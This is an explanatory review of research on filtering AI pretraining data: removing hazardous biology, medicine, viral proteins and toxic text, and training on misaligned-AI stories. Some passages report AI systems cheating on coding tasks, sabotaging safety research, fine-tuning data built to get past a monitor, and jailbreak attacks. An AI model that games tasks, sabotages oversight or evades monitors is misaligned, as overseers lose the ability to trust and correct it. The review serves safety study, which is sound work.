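On the fill-in test, every filtered model scored within two points of guessing. On the multiple-choice test, the same models kept between half and two thirds of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Some of that remaining margin probably comes from shortcuts that the correction missed. But the fill-in test is harder, and the unfiltered model beat guessing by only 11 points, so a filtered model could retain a little knowledge and still score 25%. The filters removed at least a third of the measurable knowledge and perhaps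 nearly all of it.

Filtering might also have removed the exam-style documents from which a model learns to handle multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on about 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their word list flagged. Both models improved by about two points on the corrected WMDP test, and the gap between them stayed at nearly ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score.

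The four general tests are MMLU, PIQA (physical common sense), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). The weak-filter model averaged higher than the unfiltered one, but this is only slight evidence that filtering helps. Nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA, where the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. O'Brien and colleagues report 51.9% for the unfiltered model in another comparison, so LAMBADA scores seem unstable. On the other three tests, the weak-filter model was within 0.2 points of the unfiltered one on average, and the strong-filter model was 0.8 points behind it.

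### Lost knowledge measured in training compute

Rathi and Radford converted each model's loss on medical papers into an amount of training compute because they wanted a measure that would also work for models too small to pass an exam.

Suppose a filtered model trained with compute $C$ reaches a certain loss on medical text. An unfiltered model would reach the same loss with a smaller amount of compute, $C'$. The effective compute slowdown is

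$$S = \frac{C}{C'}.$$

For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown on medicine was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal, which blanks out medical words in the training text. The model trained with token removal predicted medical papers no better than a model trained on unfiltered data with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. Shilov and colleagues' compute penalties for removable weights express the same idea as a percentage. A 95% penalty is a 20-fold slowdown, and a 7,000-fold slowdown is a penalty of about 99.99%.

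Slowdowns look dramatic partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, for example, a slowdown of 30 would mean a loss about 19% higher, and a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss about 56% higher. The second filter is clearly stronger, but it raises loss only about three times as much as the first, even though its slowdown is more than 200 times larger.

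The figure of 7,000 is also less certain than that of 30. Rathi and Radford found $C'$ from a line through the results of their unfiltered models. The smallest model, with 61 million parameters, used roughly 1/900 of the compute of the largest, because they gave larger models proportionally more text. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore seems to depend on extending that line well below the smallest model.

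Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions, then tested them on Indian medical entrance exams and questions modeled on the US medical licensing exam. Models trained on filtered data scored about as well as guessing on both. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on the US-style questions and on MMLU's medical subjects. It also slightly lowered biology scores but did not change scores in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects.

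Chat-trained versions of the models also answered health questions that people often search for, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Models trained with token filtering answered correctly up to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model, and their answers scored about three times lower for relevance and coherence. (The paper's main text gives these figures as 10 and 4.) Document filtering had a smaller effect. On everyday instructions with no medical content, all the models performed about equally well.

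Some of the answers were nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Others were fluent but false, including one that named cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. A filtered model may answer questions it lacks the knowledge for, so a developer who removes a subject that ordinary users ask about also has to train the model to decline those questions.

### Protein models trained without viruses

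The most detailed evidence on model size comes from models trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. By learning to predict hidden letters from the ones around them, a protein language model also learns which changes a protein can tolerate. Biologists use these models to design proteins and predict the effects of mutations, but the same abilities could help someone alter a virus.

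Maiwald and colleagues trained models with the architecture of ESM-2, a widely used model family, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 315 billion tokens from a public database of nearly 50 million proteins. The database records the species each protein comes from, so they could look up which proteins were viral without using a classifier.

They defined nested groups of viral proteins, called tiers, and trained separate models without each of the four broadest.

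| Tier | Proteins removed | Share of the database |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.77% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |

They used two narrower tiers only for testing. Tier 4 covers human-infecting viruses on government biosecurity lists, and tier 5 covers influenza A. Training the largest models was expensive, so they trained the 3-billion-parameter model only on the full data and on tiers 0 and 1.

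The simplest test measured the model's loss on 5,161 viral proteins absent from its training data. In the second, Maiwald and colleagues compared the model's ranking of mutations by predicted effect with laboratory measurements from 31 experiments on viral proteins. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. The table shows how removing all viral proteins (tier 1) changed each result, and how much further the loss rose when the researchers also removed similar proteins from other organisms (tier 0).

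| Parameters | Rise in viral loss, tier 1 | Change in mutation ranking, tier 1 | Further rise in viral loss, tier 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | 0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | 0.086 |

A rise of 0.173 means the filtered model gave the correct amino acid about 16% less probability on average. The change in mutation ranking was statistically significant only for the two largest models. A third test, predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch, showed the same pattern. Accuracy on viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 at 3 billion.

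Most of this effect came from a few viruses. At 650 million parameters, human-infecting viruses not on the biosecurity lists accounted for 82% of the rise in loss. Listed viruses other than influenza A accounted for 5%, and influenza A for 0.3%. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the rise among families with enough test proteins to measure.

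Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering tended to reduce performance most on the virus families that the unfiltered model predicted best, and it predicted retroviruses best of all. The unfiltered model already predicted influenza poorly, so filtering could make little difference there. The average effect is therefore a poor guide to the filter's effect on the viruses that worry biosecurity experts most. Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM-2 is weaker on viral proteins than some other protein models, and filtering the training data of one of those might have a larger effect on influenza.

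Broader filters had larger effects, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, tier 0 removed 42 times as many proteins as tier 3 and raised viral loss about 1.6 times as much. The narrower filters mostly affected the families they removed. A developer filtering protein data could therefore target particular virus families without greatly reducing the model's ability on the others.

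### Why larger models lose more

A filtered model still improves at the target domain as it grows, but more slowly than an unfiltered one. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered protein model and by 0.071 for the tier 1 model. On non-viral mutations, the two models improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231.

A larger model can learn more of the detail in its training data, including detail about viruses if the data contains them. Without viral data, it can only apply what it learns about proteins in general. Consistent with this, filtering harmed predictions of how well a viral protein functions more than predictions of its stability, which depends more on physical rules that apply to all proteins.

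Rathi and Radford saw the same trend in medical text, where both kinds of filtering caused a greater slowdown in larger models. Roland and colleagues also found it in language models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, according to Maiwald and colleagues. A simple model shows how the slowdown grows. Suppose that loss on the target domain falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ without a filter and as $bC^{-\beta}$ with one, where $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$ because the filtered model improves more slowly. Setting the two losses equal gives

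$$S = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}.$$

The exponent on $C$ is positive, so the slowdown keeps growing as developers use more compute.

Under the same model, a growing slowdown doesn't guarantee safety, because the filtered model's knowledge of the target domain also grows with compute. That knowledge matches that of an unfiltered model trained with compute $C' = C/S$, which is proportional to $C^{\beta/\alpha}$. If $\beta$ is half of $\alpha$, for example, using 10,000 times as much compute makes both the slowdown $S$ and $C'$ 100 times larger. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much it can help an attacker, which the gap between it and an unfiltered model doesn't measure.

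Longer training also widened the gap. At 650 million parameters, the difference in viral loss between the tier 0 model and the unfiltered model grew from 0.058 after 25,000 steps to 0.147 after 150,000. The original ESM-2 models trained for 500,000 steps, so the effect on fully trained models may be larger than the study measured. But Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

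### Where useful knowledge suffers

When Chen and colleagues made their filter too strict, the model lost ability mainly in chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly lowered biology scores, even though it was meant to spare biology. These losses occur partly because filters make most of their mistakes on subjects closely related to the material they target.

Even a perfect classifier would cause some of this damage. A paper on making a virus more transmissible also explains how cells take in viruses and how immune systems respond, and a model that isn't trained on it loses a chance to learn both. O'Brien and colleagues may have limited this loss by replacing the documents they removed with biology texts that their classifier had not flagged.

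The protein study shows that filtering out one subject doesn't always make a model worse at related ones. Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 at any model size, and the two largest tier 1 models became slightly better at predicting contacts in non-viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that training on viral proteins does little to help a model predict non-viral ones. Their filter also relied on species records, which are probably more accurate than a text classifier.

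Knowledge in text is often harder to separate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives hacking as an example, because attacking and defending computer networks require much of the same knowledge. It lists as open questions whether filtering can limit such closely linked abilities, and whether filtering one subject can have large unintended effects on another.

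Because MMLU's overall average can hide this kind of damage, O'Brien and colleagues scored the biology subjects separately. They found no apparent loss outside biology. But none of these studies tested skilled work in a neighbouring field, such as planning a vaccine experiment or diagnosing a network intrusion. Filtering could reduce a model's usefulness to specialists more than exam scores suggest.

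### What the tests leave unknown

O'Brien and colleagues point out that causing real harm may require abilities that WMDP doesn't measure, such as interpreting images and using software tools. Their own models could process only text. Rathi and Radford similarly complain that most of the field's tests measure knowledge and give little evidence of what a model can do with it. Risk is even harder to assess for protein models, because no benchmark converts a change in loss into a change in biological risk.

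The tests also cover a narrow range of subjects. Medicine, viral proteins and the biology in WMDP are all large bodies of factual knowledge with a distinctive vocabulary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad domains like these than on narrower behaviours. Success in filtering out medical knowledge is therefore only weak evidence that filtering would work for techniques for deceiving a human supervisor, for example.

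The lack of tests on large models is an even larger gap in the evidence. Among the language models in these studies whose size is public, the largest had 6.9 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi's medical models had up to 1.03 billion, and they say their results do not establish that the trends would continue in larger models or apply to truly hazardous abilities.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend toward more effective filtering could reverse in very capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses or from examples in a prompt. They would still want a filter in that case, because a model that has to work out a dangerous subject step by step writes down more of its reasoning, which gives a monitoring system more chances to notice.

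A capable model might also work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text. *Open Technical Problems* asks whether this can happen with data that a filter has approved, and how the risk changes with scale. The protein study offers some evidence that it can happen. Removing non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones made almost no difference to the smallest models' performance on viruses, but at 3 billion parameters it increased the effect of removing viral proteins by half. The larger models had been learning about viruses from the similar non-viral proteins, so larger models may need broader filters.

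## Toxic text and the need for bad examples

A filter against weapons knowledge works by keeping a model from learning it. Toxic text (insults, threats, obscenity and hate speech) is a different problem, because any model that writes fluently has the vocabulary for an insult. Developers want the model to avoid writing such text even though it could. Some researchers argue that a model learns to do this better if it has seen plenty of toxic text, in which case filtering that text out could do harm.

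### The argument for keeping toxic text

The argument has four premises:

1. Post-training doesn't erase a model's ability to write toxic text. It only teaches the model to avoid using that ability.
2. To avoid toxic text, the model needs an internal representation that separates it from other text.
3. A model forms this representation from examples, and more examples make it cleaner.
4. A toxicity filter removes those examples.

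If all four are true, a filtered model starts out less toxic but is harder to correct. A developer who plans to post-train the model should then leave some toxic text in the corpus.

The first premise has independent support. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that post-training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic output without removing it, and that even harmless fine-tuning can bring toxic output back. The third premise is less certain. Even if it is true, the examples might not have to come from pretraining, since a developer could supply labeled ones later. The argument also depends on post-training staying in place, which a developer can't guarantee for an open-weight model.

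### Less toxic output, but worse recognition

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested how toxicity filters affect models with 1.5 billion parameters. They started with a copy of C4 that still contained the pages its obscenity list normally removes. They scored every page with Perspective API, removed the pages above a threshold, and trained a model on the rest. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic pages.

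They then measured how often each model produced toxic text and how well it identified toxic text written by others. The table shows the average change relative to a model trained on all of C4.

| Pages removed | Text left | Identifying toxicity | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
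| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Any word on the obscenity list | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

Stricter filters reduced toxic output far more than they reduced the ability to recognize toxic text. The obscenity list removed one and a half times as much text as the 0.7 threshold, but achieved almost the same reduction in toxic output.

The loss in recognition is probably real, because recognition fell each time Longpre and colleagues tightened the threshold, both on C4 and on the Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources. However, the losses are small, and they trained only one model per setting. At the strictest threshold, most of the loss came from two sets of hateful statements designed to be hard to classify. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.6% on one of these sets, but by less than a point on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups.

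Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before each recognition test. Those examples therefore did not fully make up for the pages missing from pretraining, which counts against the idea that a developer can simply supply examples later.

The filtered models also did worse on questions unrelated to toxicity, by 2.7% on average at the strictest threshold. Longpre and colleagues suggest this may be because the models trained on less text. But quantity can't be the whole explanation, because when they used a different filter to remove low-quality pages, recognition of toxic text improved by 1.8% even though less than half the training text remained.

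Toxicity filters may also remove good writing. In the Pile, books contained the most profanity and sexual content but also scored well for quality. Leaving them out made models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at recognizing it. Filtered models may therefore have lost some ability because the filters removed well-written text, whether or not the toxic passages in it mattered.

Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text during pretraining and rely on later methods to curb toxic output. They did not test whether better recognition makes those later methods work better.

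### Training on a toxic forum

Li, Chen and colleagues tested exactly that. Their explanation starts from the way a model stores concepts. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in a model's internal representation, and a model has more concepts than it has dimensions to put them in. Some directions must therefore overlap. If $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

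$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j \rvert .$$

Entanglement limits steering, a technique that shifts a model's representation while it generates text. In simplified form, steering away from toxicity replaces the representation $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h} - \alpha \mathbf{v}_i$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This also changes the reading for every other concept $j$ by $-\alpha\,\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j$, which can be as large as $\alpha E_i$. If toxicity is less entangled, a developer can steer against it more strongly without disturbing other concepts.

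Li, Chen and colleagues first trained a tiny model to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. With that little room, average entanglement can't fall below

$$\sqrt{\frac{12-4}{(12-1)\times 4}} \approx 0.43,$$

and in practice it was about 0.8 for common patterns. It was higher for patterns that were rare in the training data, and dropped sharply as they became more common. This supports the third premise in a very simple setting.

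They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps. They kept the amount of C4 constant so that no model lost clean text, and they trained two models at each setting. General ability barely changed. With equal amounts of training, MMLU scores ranged from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% when 4chan made up 20% of the data.

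To see how cleanly the models represented toxicity, the researchers fed them 8,960 statements from ToxiGen and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on the output of each attention head. An accurate probe means that the head's output separates toxic statements from harmless ones. Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan text were more accurate by about one percentage point on average. The increase was small, but the model also had more heads with very accurate probes, and steering acts on those heads.

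The next table compares the clean model with one trained on 10% 4chan text. The first two pairs of columns give the toxicity of the models' output, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The RealToxicityPrompts prompts are sentence openings that tend to produce toxic continuations. The last pair gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a treatment damages the model's general ability.

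| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 4chan | RealToxicity, clean | RealToxicity, 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
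| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic whenever both received the same treatment. With steering, toxicity was lowest when the share of 4chan data was 10%. It rose at higher shares but stayed below that of the steered clean model. Li, Chen and colleagues advise developers to experiment to find the right share for their own models.

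Comparing the two models at the same steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because the same strength damaged its general ability more. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model did about equal damage, with losses of 2.85 and 2.88. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Weak steering of the 4chan model, however, brought toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts down about as far as medium steering did for the clean model, with less damage.

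The result is more convincing for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of post-training that teaches the model to prefer the better of two answers. With DPO, the two models' losses were almost equal, and the 4chan model was less toxic by 11 points on one test and 17 on the other. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers, the 4chan model's advantage was only about two points.

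Li, Chen and colleagues also ran an automated jailbreak search against both models, using 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on each model. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. The difference of 15 requests could be chance. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's language more than the clean model's, so some attacks may have failed only because the model could no longer write a coherent answer.

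The study supports the argument in the case of small models and toxicity, as long as the steering stays in place. Steering happens while the model runs, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out, and would then have the more toxic of the two models.

### Propensity and knowledge

These results seem to conflict with those of O'Brien and colleagues, who found that filtering out weapons knowledge produced durable safeguards. They suggest that both can be true because toxicity is a propensity and, unlike weapons knowledge, doesn't depend on precise facts. Trying to comply with a harmful request is a propensity too. They suspect that exposure to bad examples helps a model control its propensities, but that this doesn't apply to precise knowledge.

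A simple formula shows why the two cases could differ. For a harmful request to do damage, the model has to comply and its answer has to work:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{answer works} \mid \text{complies}).$$

Suppose an unfiltered model complies with 10% of requests for weapons advice, and 80% of its answers would work. The chance of harm is 8%. Now suppose that filtering weakens the model's refusals, so that it complies with 20% of requests, but only 5% of its answers would work. The chance of harm falls to 1%. With insults, nearly 100% of the answers work whether or not the data was filtered, so if filtering doubles compliance, it also doubles the harm.

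O'Brien and colleagues tested their explanation on two chat models from *Safety Pretraining*, the study by Maini and colleagues in which training only on safe pages made refusals less durable. One model was trained on unfiltered web text and the other on text filtered for harmful content. Their attacks included fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, and prompts containing examples of an assistant complying. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was much more vulnerable to the prompts. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered biology models, by contrast, had resisted fine-tuning far better than models with other safeguards.

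This fits the explanation but tests it only weakly. O'Brien and colleagues proposed the distinction after seeing the conflicting results. The chat models had only 1.7 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the biology models, and were trained differently. The researchers also used GPT-4o to grade the chat models' answers both on whether the model tried to comply and on how correct and specific the answer was, so the grade combines the two factors that the explanation separates.

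Many harmful requests involve both propensity and knowledge. For example, a model needs to know how banks write to customers to write an email that impersonates one, and it can learn this from genuine letters. Filtering out scam scripts would hardly make its emails less convincing, but it might make the model worse at recognising a scam. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a developer should keep most text about fraud, especially warnings and news reports, and remove only precise details, such as a way around one payment company's identity checks.

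Hacking depends more on knowledge. Exploiting a flaw in a program can require facts that appear in only a few technical write-ups, which a filter could remove. But much of the work is ordinary programming, which developers want a model to learn, and a model that programs well may find flaws just by reading the code. If the explanation is right, filtering should work for obscure techniques and do little about simple attacks. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this, because they treated text about hacking as harmless when they built their biology filter.

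### Bad behaviour that a filter can't see

Developers have to find bad examples before they can remove them or keep a measured share of them. This is hard when the concern is a model's propensities, because a model can pick up a bad tendency from text that doesn't display it.

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. Researchers fine-tuned a model on programming answers that contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for, and it began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a version of the experiment in which the user asked for insecure code and gave a reason. The answers still contained insecure code, but the model showed almost no misalignment, so the effect depended on what the code implied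 about the assistant that wrote it.

The researcher Owain Evans gives another example in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers then had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. A filter for examples of sabotage would not have flagged the coding tasks.

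Developers can also make use of this same dependence on context. In inoculation prompting, they train a model on examples of cheating but add a prompt that asks for it. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the model then doesn't learn to cheat. This supports a weaker version of the argument for bad examples, that a model can safely learn from them if the surrounding text makes clear why the behaviour occurred.

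Subliminal learning is harder to explain. Cloud and other researchers reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example.
2. They have the teacher continue sequences of numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers alone.

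The student sometimes becomes fond of cats too. A person or a classifier reading the numbers would find nothing to remove.

Researchers disagree about how often this would happen outside such experiments. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small add-on to the model. If that is right, subliminal learning is less of a concern for pretraining, which changes all the weights. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so researchers can't check whether those results also depended on LoRA.

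*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) provides related evidence from models that use software tools. Researchers instructed a model to generate records of an AI agent at work and to include harmful actions. They then removed the harmful actions and trained other models on what was left. Those models still became misaligned. The researchers suspect that the instructions influenced the records throughout, perhaps in the choice of words or the order of the agent's steps, but they did not establish which.

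In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone tries to deceive the filter, which nobody was doing in the cases above. They had Claude write fine-tuning examples meant to make a small test model misaligned while getting past a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided, so the result doesn't show how often such data turns up by accident.

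A filter that judges each document separately also misses how harmless examples can strengthen the effect of bad ones, which Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in small models in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*. They fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating, each with a prompt that asked for cheating. The model then gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much like a model without this fine-tuning. When they mixed in harmless examples with an ordinary prompt, so that only a fifth of the data showed cheating, the rate rose to 16% when the cheating prompt was present. The rate didn't change under an ordinary prompt, so a developer who tested the model in the usual way would miss the problem.

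Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that when every example contains both the special prompt and the cheating, the model tends to link cheating with the task itself. Harmless examples of the same task show that the task alone doesn't lead to cheating, so the model links cheating to the prompt instead. Whether an example does harm therefore depends on the rest of the training set.

All of these experiments used fine-tuning, where a small, uniform set of examples can have a large effect. A pretraining corpus is far bigger and more varied, so the same effects might be weaker there.

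### Text about misbehaving AI

*Alignment Pretraining* examines a propensity during pretraining. Web text includes many stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model that learns from these texts how AI systems behave might act the same way when a prompt identifies it as an AI assistant.

*Alignment Pretraining* compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters whose training data differed only in its text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on text from which a word filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems choosing to act badly in difficult situations, and the other's showed them choosing to act well.

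The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option for an AI in some situation. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered situations from the article-based questions but not from the textbook-based ones. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any post-training.

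| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, which is a problem for any general claim that a model must see bad behaviour to avoid it. The result also complicates O'Brien and colleagues' explanation, since choosing to deceive people is a propensity and the filter reduced it. Filtering may have helped here because a story about a treacherous AI describes the character the model will later have to play, whereas an insult on a forum shows how some people talk.

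Adding good examples helped much more than filtering, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The good stories often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, so they also show the model what to avoid. The researchers see this as consistent with the findings of Li, Chen and colleagues. The filtered model had seen almost nothing, good or bad, about AI systems in such situations.

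The harm from bad stories is less clear. A model that chose between the two options at random would score 50%, as would one that always chose the first, because the researchers averaged over both orders. The score of 51% therefore shows that the model lost a slight preference for good behaviour, not that it gained one for bad behaviour. The bad stories made no difference on the textbook questions.

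All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good stories chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model given bad stories also ended up better than the ordinary one, as the 4chan models did after treatment. However, when the researchers added bad stories only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted through post-training in some cases.

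Adding good stories lowered average scores on seven general tests by two to four points and didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that training on artificial documents after pretraining didn't prevent the wider misalignment that follows when a model learns to cheat on its tasks.

*Alignment Pretraining* still describes a use for filters. Detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, for example, could help a model work out when someone is watching it. These accounts contain precise knowledge found in a small number of documents, the kind of material O'Brien and colleagues expect filters to remove well.

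## Whether a model can refuse questions on a subject it was not taught

Developers want a filtered model to refuse dangerous questions about the subject they removed. But models that had seen fewer examples of toxic text were worse at recognising it, so a model that has seen little virology might also be bad at recognising dangerous virology questions.

Two groups tested this for technical knowledge in 2026, and their results seem to disagree. Rathi and Radford found that a model that had barely learned medicine was easier to train to refuse medical questions. Lee, Han and Yun, in *Mark, Don't Erase*, found that a model refused more selectively when it kept more of the dangerous knowledge.

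### Refusals, wrong answers and correct answers

A model can refuse a dangerous question, answer it wrongly because it lacks the knowledge, or answer it correctly. Multiple-choice scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers, because both count as incorrect. A model could score 18% on WMDP by refusing most questions or by guessing slightly worse than chance.

A model that was not taught a subject will not necessarily refuse questions about it. Before Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse, the models often answered medical questions with nonsense or confident falsehoods. One model attributed botulism to "bullying, peer pressure, and social media".

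*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model trained without such filtering. Of 784 factual questions, the model answered 235 correctly, answered 402 incorrectly and refused 147. Every question it refused was about something too recent to be in its training data, and nearly all of those questions named a year. It never refused questions about obscure older facts, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. It had apparently learned to refuse questions that looked too recent, rather than questions it couldn't answer.

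The model's internal state still contained some information about whether it would refuse or answer wrongly. Kazei trained a simple classifier to predict this from the state just before the first word of the reply, and it was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that saw only the question. When Kazei altered the state to favour refusal, the model began its replies like refusals, but only about a third of those replies went on to decline. Altering it in the opposite direction turned most refusals into confident wrong answers and left the correct answers intact. *Do I Know This Entity? (2024)* reports a related effect in Google's Gemma models. Strengthening an internal feature that normally responds to familiar names made a model more likely to invent facts about a made-up athlete.

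These results suggest that a model's refusals are partly separate from its knowledge, which matters if an attacker removes the refusals. When Łucki and colleagues undid refusal training in a model that knew hazardous biology, it recovered most of its correct answers. If the model had never learned the subject, the attacker would mostly get wrong answers. Kazei's evidence for this is limited because the detailed tests used one small model and general-knowledge questions.

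Wrong answers can still be dangerous. Lee and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, the WMDP biology questions without the answer options, so it had to write its own answers. One language model judged whether each answer was correct. Three models, including that one, checked for actionable detail, such as procedures, quantities or materials that could help someone produce a biological hazard. An answer counted as actionable if at least one of the three found such detail.

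| Treatment | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Contains actionable detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 0.5% | 56.7% | 45.0% |
| Plain refusal training | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| RMU (unlearning) | 8.4% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 13.8% |
| NPO (unlearning) | 2.5% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 16.9% |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.8% | 6.9% |

After RMU, 8.4% of the answers were correct and 13.8% contained actionable detail. Since the model almost never refused, at least 5% of its answers must have been both wrong and actionable. For NPO, another unlearning method, the figure was at least 14%. On the 142 questions whose correct answers the judges considered most hazardous, about 39% of answers contained actionable detail after either unlearning method, compared with 2.8% after plain refusal training.

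The judges did not see the correct answers, so they measured how specific an answer was, not whether its details were true. A false quantity might only waste an attacker's time, but a wrong answer can still include correct facts about a related procedure. RMU also mostly hides knowledge, so a model trained on filtered data, which the comparison did not include, might have fewer true details to offer.

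### Training filtered models to refuse health questions

To test whether a filtered model can learn to refuse, Rathi and Radford further trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models on two datasets. They trained the models to give one-sentence refusals to questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of commonly searched health questions. They also trained them to respond normally to everyday instructions from Alpaca, after removing anything medical from that dataset.

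They then tested the models on questions held back from both sets, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each reply was a refusal. They ran the refusal training three times with different random seeds. The results depended heavily on the type of filter:

- With token removal, which blanks out medical words in the training text, the model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. Its refusals of everyday instructions did not noticeably increase.
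- With loss masking, which leaves medical words in place but doesn't train the model to predict them, the model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model did. It also answered everyday instructions normally.
- With document filtering, the model refused everyday instructions almost as often as health questions.

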